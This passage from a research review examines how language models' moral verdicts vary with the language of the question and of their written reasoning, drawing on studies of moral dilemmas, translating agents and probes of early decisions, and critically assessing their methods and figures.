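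The models usually settled on the topic first, then the culture, then the answer. They tended to settle on the right culture later when it was less represented. Before that, the descriptions often mentioned a wider region, a similar culture or a default culture that depended on the model. For a question about Korea, for example, they may mention Japan first. This pattern differs from a single Anglophone starting point.

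The decoder is itself a language model, so its mentions of Japan could partly come from its own associations with Asian snacks. Yu and colleagues found that its explanations resembled the reasons the original model went on to give more closely than explanations decoded from science questions did. The decoder therefore probably picks up real information, though this check doesn't verify each word. The questions were also in English and named or implied the culture, so the results can't show what a Chinese prompt that doesn't mention a country would activate.

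### Moral judgments collected in six languages

The broadest evidence on moral judgments in several languages comes from *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 13 open-weight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Of its four datasets, two were translated from English and one from Chinese. For the fourth, UniMoral, speakers of each language provided both the dilemmas and the judgments, with 194 dilemmas per language.

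The study scores the models with weighted F1, which combines their success on each possible answer. A perfect score is 1, and guessing between two equally common answers gives about 0.5. These are some of the results for UniMoral.

| | English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 models | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
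| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

On average, the models agreed far more with English speakers about English dilemmas than with Hindi speakers about Hindi ones. Farid and colleagues stress that neither translation nor English-origin labels can explain this gap. But it almost disappears in the largest model. There, English ranks third, and agreement levels for all six languages are within 0.09 of one another.

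The dataset originally in Chinese is less informative. Farid and colleagues report that the models scored highest on it in Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. Since each case has a right and a wrong answer, these scores are close to chance, and the order of the languages means little.

An English advantage shows that models match English speakers in English better than they match Hindi speakers in Hindi, but not that their Hindi answers match what English speakers would say. A model that applied American norms to Hindi dilemmas should still match Hindi speakers fairly often, because the two populations presumably agree about many cases. The average of 0.32 is well below guessing, which looks more like a malfunction than the use of American norms.

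### Values that match nobody's profile very well

The people who judged the UniMoral dilemmas also filled in a questionnaire on moral foundations. Farid and colleagues tested whether these people's scores for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity predicted the models' choices in the same language. Care was not a significant predictor in any of the six languages, and no foundation was in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. Fairness scores were negatively associated with the models' choices in English and positively associated with them in Spanish.

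The models therefore don't seem to adopt the values of the community whose language they are using. But the match is poor in English as well, so these results don't show them applying an English-speaking community's values everywhere. With only 194 dilemmas per language, the test could also miss moderate effects. It would help to know how well the questionnaire scores predict the same people's choices, because if that link is weak, we should expect a weak link in the models too.

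The models' explanations were more alike than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B classify the explanations that Qwen3.5-27B wrote under ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, was the most common in every language except Hindi, where duty-based ethics came first. The researchers see this as a Western-oriented pattern that extends to Arabic, Chinese and Russian.

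The materials may have encouraged that pattern. Some prompts told the model to apply a particular ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The list of ten theories comes largely from Western philosophy and has no category for Confucian ethics, so an argument from *xiào* would have to count as duty, virtue or care. Written explanations like these may or may not affect the verdict.

### Looking for the answers in the training text

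Farid and colleagues could look directly for an English source in the training text of one model, OLMo-2-32B, because that text is public. They used OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training text. They ran it on 26,382 answers in English, 6,072 answers in Chinese to prompts from the dataset of Chinese origin, and 970 answers to UniMoral prompts in the five languages other than English.

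Only about 3 per cent of the tokens in the English answers were in passages that matched the training text, and the share was similarly low in other languages. Of the matching text, 86 per cent was in the model's step-by-step reasoning and about 1 per cent in the decision itself. Right and wrong answers overlapped with the training text equally often. The model was evidently not copying memorised moral verdicts.

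Most of the matching pages were in the language of the answer. Among matches with a web address, the share was 97 per cent for English answers, 89 per cent for Chinese and 85 per cent for Spanish. This appears to count against an English source, because the model seems to draw on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese.

But a word-for-word search will match a Chinese sentence to Chinese pages even if the model learned the norm behind it from English text and only the wording from Chinese. The search would therefore miss the kind of transfer between languages that a shared concept space makes possible. The pages also suggest that the matches often reflect wording. For Chinese, the page with the most matches came from an essay-writing service and dealt with the self-interest of company executives. Farid and colleagues say that the matches don't establish what caused a judgment.

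Nine of the ten pages most frequently matched to Hindi answers were in English, but they included an Indian court judgment and commentary on education in India. If a model learned a norm from pages like these, it would be learning an Indian norm from English text.

This evidence doesn't prove that any of these models' moral judgments come from English. A better test would train two models on the same text, except that one would see no English discussions of family duty. If the models' advice in Chinese differed, the English discussions would have contributed to it.

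### Tuning in English

If a model gives Anglophone advice, the cause could be tuning rather than a shared space built from English text. Developers usually tune a model partly on people's preferences between possible answers. If most of those people write in English and prefer polite, egalitarian advice that respects individual choice, tuning could create the default that CultureLens found.

Some findings make this plausible. Arif and colleagues tuned their three models on model-written advice that followed the norms of named countries. When the prompt named the country, the share of answers that fit its norms rose by 4.5 to 11.8 points for countries in the tuning data, and by less for countries outside it. A fairly small amount of tuning can therefore change which norms a model applies. Yamamoto and colleagues found that further training on general language tests can also reduce a model's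 cultural understanding, if it changes parts of the model with many culture-general neurons.

The default may also depend on who develops the model. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, report that Western models consistently put values such as autonomy first, while Chinese models favour harmony. But Western and Chinese developers probably use different training text as well as different tuning, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

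None of these studies isolates the effect of preference tuning in English. To do that, researchers could tune two copies of the same untuned model on the same questions, one using American raters' preferences and the other using Chinese raters' preferences. If only the first copy then advised the man to stay where he is when answering in Chinese, the tuning would be responsible.

### Understanding English better

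A model may also look Anglophone because it makes fewer mistakes in English, which probably explains a good part of the English advantage in Farid and colleagues' results. In Hindi, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.93 on questions about justice and 0.13 on questions about duties and rules. Problems with the prompt or answer format are a more likely cause than a different moral outlook, which seems unlikely to produce a nearly perfect score on one set and a score far below guessing on the other. In at least one published example, the Hindi run produced no answer that the researchers' program could read.

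Better comprehension can't explain the gap in CultureLens, where every prompt is in English. It is also a weak explanation for the effect of local words in Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment, since the name of a dish does not improve a model's understanding of Bengali.

To distinguish poor comprehension from Anglophone norms in a model's moral judgments, researchers could have Hindi and English speakers judge the same dilemmas, then ask the model in Hindi only about those on which the two groups disagree. If the model understood Hindi poorly, its answers would match each group's about half the time. If it applied Anglophone norms, its answers would tend to match the English speakers', and would do so more consistently as its Hindi improved.

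## Whether judgments follow the hidden states or the language of written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning (the chain of thought) before they answer, and this reasoning can be in a different language from the question. The man with the ageing father can ask in Chinese while the model reasons in English, or the other way round. If English-like middle layers fixed the verdict, the language of the reasoning should matter little, since the model would only be putting an existing decision into Chinese or English.

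Written reasoning and hidden states aren't separate, because by the time a model gives a verdict, its hidden states depend partly on its own reasoning, which may run to hundreds of words. But an experiment can test whether the verdict is already settled when the reasoning starts.

### Changing one language at a time

A test that compares an English question answered in English with a Chinese question answered in Chinese changes both the language of the question and the language of the reasoning. Li and colleagues separated the two by giving models each dilemma in English and in Chinese and having them reason about each version in both languages. To set the reasoning language, they told the model, for example, that it was "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese".

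The study used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and another 1,048 adapted from a Chinese benchmark. Each model judged whether the writer had acted wrongly. Thirteen models were tested, but only nine completed all four conditions. Gemini-2.5-Flash and o4-mini didn't reason in Chinese even when told to, and Kimi-K2 and Llama-4-Maverick don't produce separate reasoning text.

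Let *Y(input, reasoning)* be the percentage of a model's verdicts that are harsh, meaning that the writer acted wrongly. With EN for English and CN for Chinese, the two effects are

*input effect = ½ × [ |Y(CN, EN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(EN, CN)| ]*

*reasoning effect = ½ × [ |Y(EN, CN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(CN, EN)| ]*

Suppose a model gives these percentages of harsh verdicts (the figures are invented):

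| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English dilemma | 45 | 37 |
| Chinese dilemma | 42 | 34 |

Switching the dilemma to Chinese lowers the rate by 3 points in both columns (the input effect), and switching the reasoning to Chinese lowers it by 8 points in both rows (the reasoning effect). Someone who tested only the matched conditions would see a drop from 45 to 34 but couldn't tell how much of it came from the language of the dilemma and how much from the language of the reasoning.

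In the real experiment, the reasoning effect averaged 7.2 points on the Reddit dilemmas and 6.9 on the Chinese dilemmas, while the input effect averaged 3.5 and 3.3. So if the instruction changed only the language of the reasoning, the verdict isn't wholly fixed before the reasoning starts.

### How solid the two-to-one ratio is

The ratio depends heavily on a few models. Ernie-4.5-21B, from the Chinese company Baidu, had a reasoning effect of more than 20 points on the Reddit dilemmas, while both effects were below 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4. The paper's figures are also not fully consistent. Applying the formulas to the rates it lists for each model gives a reasoning effect of 11.3 and an input effect of 7.2 on the Reddit dilemmas, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese ones. The reasoning effect is larger either way, but the ratio ranges from about 1.6 to 3.

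Ernie's results also show that the instruction to reason in a particular language can affect verdicts even when the language of the reasoning stays the same. When the dilemma was in Chinese, Ernie often didn't follow the instruction to reason in English, and on the dilemmas of Chinese origin it never did. It reasoned in Chinese on those dilemmas under both instructions, yet 43.6 per cent of its verdicts were harsh when it was told to reason in English and 31.5 per cent when it was told to reason in Chinese. In the six models that followed the instruction more than 90 per cent of the time, the reasoning effect was 5.2 points and the input effect 3.5.

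Li and colleagues used language models to translate the dilemmas, then checked the results because a bad translation could create or hide an input effect. Ratings of how strongly each moral foundation figured in a story correlated at 0.83 or more between the two versions, and two bilingual members of the team read a sample and found the moral framing intact. But the translations do adapt some details. In one Reddit story, YouTube became the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and a text message became a WeChat message. These changes move the story to China, so the input effect may include the effect of a different setting.

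Repeating the test with Google Translate gave similar average effects for the Reddit dilemmas in the eight models that completed it, 7.8 points for reasoning and 3.4 for input. This is evidence against the first translator having caused the result. But Ernie's reasoning effect was 27.9 points in this version, and without Ernie the averages are 4.9 and 2.9. In five of the eight models, the input effect was about as large as the reasoning effect or larger.

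### Average shifts and individual verdicts

An average shift of a few points leaves most verdicts unchanged, but opposite changes can cancel out in the average. In the invented example, an 8-point drop over 100 dilemmas could mean that eight harsh verdicts became lenient, or that 14 became lenient and six became harsh, for a total of 20 changed verdicts.

The real results look more like the second case. The table shows how many verdicts flipped when only one language changed, averaged over the nine models.

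| | Input language changed | Reasoning language changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit dilemmas | 18.3% | 17.8% |
| Chinese dilemmas | 16.1% | 13.1% |

More than four in five verdicts stayed the same. Among those that flipped, the input language mattered at least as much as the reasoning language. Chinese reasoning tended to make verdicts more lenient, while Chinese input made some models harsher and others more lenient, so its effects largely cancelled out and are hard to see in the headline result.

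Some of these flips may have little to do with language, since borderline verdicts could also change if someone reworded the English story. Without knowing how often rewording alone changes a verdict, it is hard to say how much of the 18 per cent to attribute to Chinese. *GYROval* (2026), which measures value choices in short scenarios, found only slight shifts when it switched to Russian prompts. Earlier work by the same team found much larger shifts with single attitude questions, so the form of the test matters too.

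### The same priorities with a different severity

To see what lay behind the shifts, Li and colleagues predicted each model's verdicts from the moral foundations in the stories:

*log-odds of a harsh verdict = b₀ + Σ b(foundation) × score(foundation)*

The score runs from −2 to +2 and records how much the story's writer cares about that foundation. Each *b(foundation)* is that foundation's weight in the model's verdicts, and *b₀* is the model's general severity. Authority counts as two foundations here, one for the family and one for institutions.

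The order of the weights was similar in the all-English and all-Chinese conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Overall severity changed more, especially when the reasoning language changed. Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep their priorities in Chinese but apply them more leniently. This resembles the earlier example of a model with one direction for filial duty but a different threshold in each language.

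The weights for purity and institutional authority changed more with the language of the story than with the language of the reasoning, though the purity ratings were the least reliable. The weight for family authority, the closest to filial piety, changed by only 0.05 to 0.08 whichever language was switched.

Individual cases can still look like a change of values. In one Reddit story, a woman learns that her brother has a secret daughter and tells their parents. A model judged that she had violated her brother's privacy in the all-English condition, but that she had acted out of concern for the truth within the family in the all-Chinese condition. Li and colleagues chose this case because the verdict and the moral ratings both changed sharply, so it isn't typical. The input and the reasoning also switched languages together, so the case doesn't show which switch was responsible.

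The shift also doesn't bring the models closer to Chinese annotators' judgments overall. In the adapted Chinese dataset, half of the human labels are harsh, though this is only a rough guide to opinion in China because it comes from converting multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no ones. When the dilemmas were in Chinese, switching the reasoning from English to Chinese lowered the models' average share of harsh judgments from 32.6 to 29.7 per cent.

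### What else changes with the reasoning language

Li and colleagues say that they control the language of the visible text but not the internal computation. The visible reasoning also differed in length, with the Chinese about a quarter as long as the English in characters. Chinese needs fewer characters to say the same thing, but the models may also have deliberated less, and lenient verdicts tended to go with shorter explanations.

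The instruction also gave the model the identity of a native speaker. To test whether this mattered, the researchers told three models to answer in Chinese but apply the same moral standards as in English. On 30 dilemmas, flips fell from 50.0 to 36.7 per cent in Ernie, from 28.6 to 25.0 in Qwen3-235B and from 11.5 to 7.7 in Claude. The drops for Qwen and Claude amount to about one dilemma each.

A model may also reason less well outside English. In *MET* (2026), a study of multilingual moral reasoning, forcing the small model Qwen3-4B to reason in the user's language without further training lowered its performance by 2.17 points on average. If the same happens in larger models, some of the reasoning effect could come from mistakes.

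Another comparison by Li and colleagues seems to support the view that the written text causes verdicts to differ. They kept the story's language fixed and compared each model's verdict after reasoning in English with its verdict after reasoning in Chinese. The verdicts differed in 19.3 per cent of 13,017 pairs, but in only 2.9 per cent of pairs where the reasoning and the final explanation were both very similar. However, the model writes the explanation after the verdict, to justify it, so selecting pairs with similar explanations tends to exclude those with opposite verdicts. When only the reasoning had to be similar, the verdicts still differed in 14.5 per cent of pairs.

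A better test would hold the argument constant and change only the language. Researchers could translate a model's English reasoning about the ageing father into Chinese, substitute it for the model's own Chinese reasoning, and ask for the verdict. If the verdict matched the one reached in English, the reasoning effect would come from models producing different arguments in Chinese. If it differed, the language would be affecting the verdict independently of the argument.

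Written reasoning seems to diverge between languages as it goes on. Farid and colleagues traced moral content through the steps of written reasoning in six languages and found that it was fairly stable in the early and middle steps but varied much more near the end. Loyalty, authority and purity differed most between languages, while care differed little. The early steps may restate the dilemma, which would make them similar in any language.

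### Agents that translate before they act

Some models visibly work through English. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) tested eight models as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a search engine or a calculator. It gave the models the same tasks in 41 languages and compared the sequences of tools they called. The tools were only names that the models could write, and nothing actually ran.

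A model may also take different steps when it gets the same task twice in the same language. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore ran everything twice and calculated

*retention = agreement between languages ÷ agreement between two runs in one language*

With random sampling switched off, four large models kept 71 to 73 per cent of their usual agreement when the language changed. But unrelated sequences agree a good deal by chance, and correcting for this cuts the figure to about a fifth of its original value.

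On the five benchmarks adapted from public datasets, these models called the "Translate" tool more than any other. They also wrote about 99 per cent of their reasoning in basic Latin characters, even when the prompt was in Hindi or Tamil. To test whether translation matters, the researchers removed the tool in one set of runs and required it as the first step for non-English tasks in another.

Removing the translation step appeared to make the sequences more alike across languages in all four models. But it also made the sequences shorter, and shorter sequences have fewer places to differ. To correct for this, the researchers matched runs for length in two ways. In the table, "agreement" means agreement between languages.

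| Model | Runs that began with "Translate" before any change | Change in agreement without the tool, uncorrected | The same, matched for length in two ways | Benchmarks where removal lowered agreement | Benchmarks where making it compulsory raised agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 43% | +0.020 | +0.002 and +0.006 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70% | +0.023 | −0.043 and −0.035 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
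| Llama-4-Maverick | 81% | +0.055 | −0.051 and +0.012 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84% | +0.062 | −0.023 and +0.066 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that translating into English causally affects how consistently these agents act. The result is clear for Gemma. For Llama-4 and Qwen3, the two matching methods give opposite signs, and four out of six benchmarks is close to what chance would produce. The evidence from requiring models to translate is somewhat stronger, because the researchers had correctly predicted that it would help most where models didn't already translate first.

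They also told two of the models to write their reasoning in the language of the task. For tasks in non-Latin scripts, Gemma did so in 0.79 per cent of runs and Sarvam-M, which its developers specialised for Indian languages, in 0.08 per cent. In the moral dilemmas, by contrast, models told to reason in Chinese about an English story almost always did. The models and the format were different, and the agents had to follow a template with the English labels "Thought" and "Action", which may have kept them reasoning in English.

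This route depends on written English, but not necessarily on English-like hidden states. It could still affect values, for instance if an agent lost part of the meaning of *xiào* when it translated the man's question. Whether that happens is unknown, because the tasks in this study were mostly reading and commonsense questions.

### Thinking in one language and answering in another

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, kept the question and answer in English and changed only the language of the reasoning. They started the model's reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking" translated into one of 14 other languages, and the model usually continued in that language.

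They asked open-ended questions 15 times each and counted how many different answers came back:

*distinct score = number of different answers ÷ number of samples*

Reasoning in a language other than English raised the average score by 5.3 to 7.7 percentage points in four models. For Qwen3-8B, the score rose from 28.6 to 36.0 per cent, or from about 4.3 to 5.4 different answers out of 15. In that model, reasoning in Hebrew scored 41.3 per cent, while reasoning in Chinese scored 29.0 per cent, almost the same as English. Gains were generally larger for languages whose hidden states during reasoning were further from the English ones.

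The hidden states also fell into separate regions for each reasoning language, even in the middle layers. This doesn't rule out the view that the middle layers are shared. Xu and Zhang averaged the states over all the words of the reasoning, and a model writing in Hebrew has to keep track of which language it is using. The same separation would appear if the model used shared concepts and added information about the language.

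They also used questions from the World Values Survey, where mixing 15 reasoning languages spread the answers more widely than reasoning only in English. On a scale from 0 (always the same answer) to 100, the spread rose from 40.0 to 59.0 in Qwen3-8B and from 40.1 to 50.4 in Qwen3-32B. In the larger model, asking for varied answers in English produced a slightly wider spread than mixing languages, at 53.4.

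The result shows that the value a model expresses in English can depend on the language it reasoned in, so its verdict is not always fixed before it starts reasoning. A wider spread doesn't mean a better match with any society, though, since a model that picked its answers at random would score 100.

### Answers that exist before the reasoning

There is also evidence that models sometimes have an answer before they write any reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* tested this with mathematics problems in 11 languages. The researchers had a model reason in the language of the problem, cut the text off at various points, and made the model answer immediately. With no written reasoning, it solved about a fifth of the school-level problems on the first attempt in languages such as English, French and Chinese.

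To measure hidden reasoning, they counted correct answers that the model hadn't yet written down:

*score = average over cut-off points of [accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers already in the text)]*

In the 32-billion-parameter model, the score was 0.53 for English, 0.45 for Chinese and 0.30 for Swahili. These scores were partly due to memorised answers. When the researchers changed one number in problems that a model had solved without reasoning, it still gave the old answer about 30 per cent of the time. On competition problems, the score fell to 0.06 even in English, so the model needed the written steps for hard problems.

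The correct answer also rose in the logit lens's predictions across layers in a similar way in every language. The logit lens is less of a problem here than with words, because the answer is a number, written the same way in English and Chinese. The similarity is consistent with a procedure shared across languages, though not necessarily the English-centred one the researchers propose.

Decisions about actions can also form early. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe that could often predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. Steering along the direction they found reversed the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning then often justified the reversed decision. Similarly, a model that had already settled on advice for the man could write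 a plausible argument for it in either language.

A probe placed late in the reasoning may detect the next word rather than a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe was no better than chance at finding the final answer sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, but was right 86 per cent of the time one token before. This problem is less of a concern for a probe used before the reasoning begins.

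The evidence on whether written reasoning changes value judgments is mixed. In *GYROval*, 90 to 97 per cent of choices stayed the same when the researchers switched written reasoning on or off. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that reasoning consistently shifts models towards the values Schwartz calls self-enhancement and conservation. Both findings can be true, since a few changes in the same direction can shift an average. Neither comparison varies the reasoning language, but if most value choices stay the same without reasoning, most should also stay the same when the reasoning is in a different language.

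### What each view can say

The four in five verdicts that didn't change fit the English-centred view, as do the agents that kept reasoning in English. But the unchanged verdicts don't favour that view over a language-neutral one, because a model with a language-neutral space would also tend to give the same verdict in both languages. Since the other verdicts did change, supporters of the English-centred view would have to give up the idea that English-like middle layers fix every verdict. They could say instead that the model picks its concepts in an English-centred space, and that the Chinese words it writes then influence the next step. This is plausible, but it no longer predicts that the reasoning language should matter little.

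The shared-space view explains the stable priorities most easily. If Chinese reasoning makes every judgment more lenient by the same amount, only verdicts near the threshold will flip. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues estimate that many of the same dilemmas flip whether the input language or the reasoning language changes. A uniform shift would flip verdicts in only one direction, but when the reasoning switched from English to Chinese, 32 per cent of the flips went from lenient to harsh. Some of these come from models that became harsher overall in Chinese. The rest could be noise, or Chinese reasoning could bring in considerations that the English reasoning lacked.

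The language-specific view would predict that last possibility. In another Reddit story, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her, to stop showering together. The English verdict was that she had needlessly restricted guests who were under great stress. The Chinese verdict was in her favour, partly because sharing a shower "can cause awkwardness in Chinese family culture". The model may have learned this from Chinese text, or it may have taken the instruction to be a native Chinese speaker as a cue to mention Chinese families. Rerunning the dilemma with an instruction that sets the reasoning language but gives the model no nationality would help distinguish these explanations.
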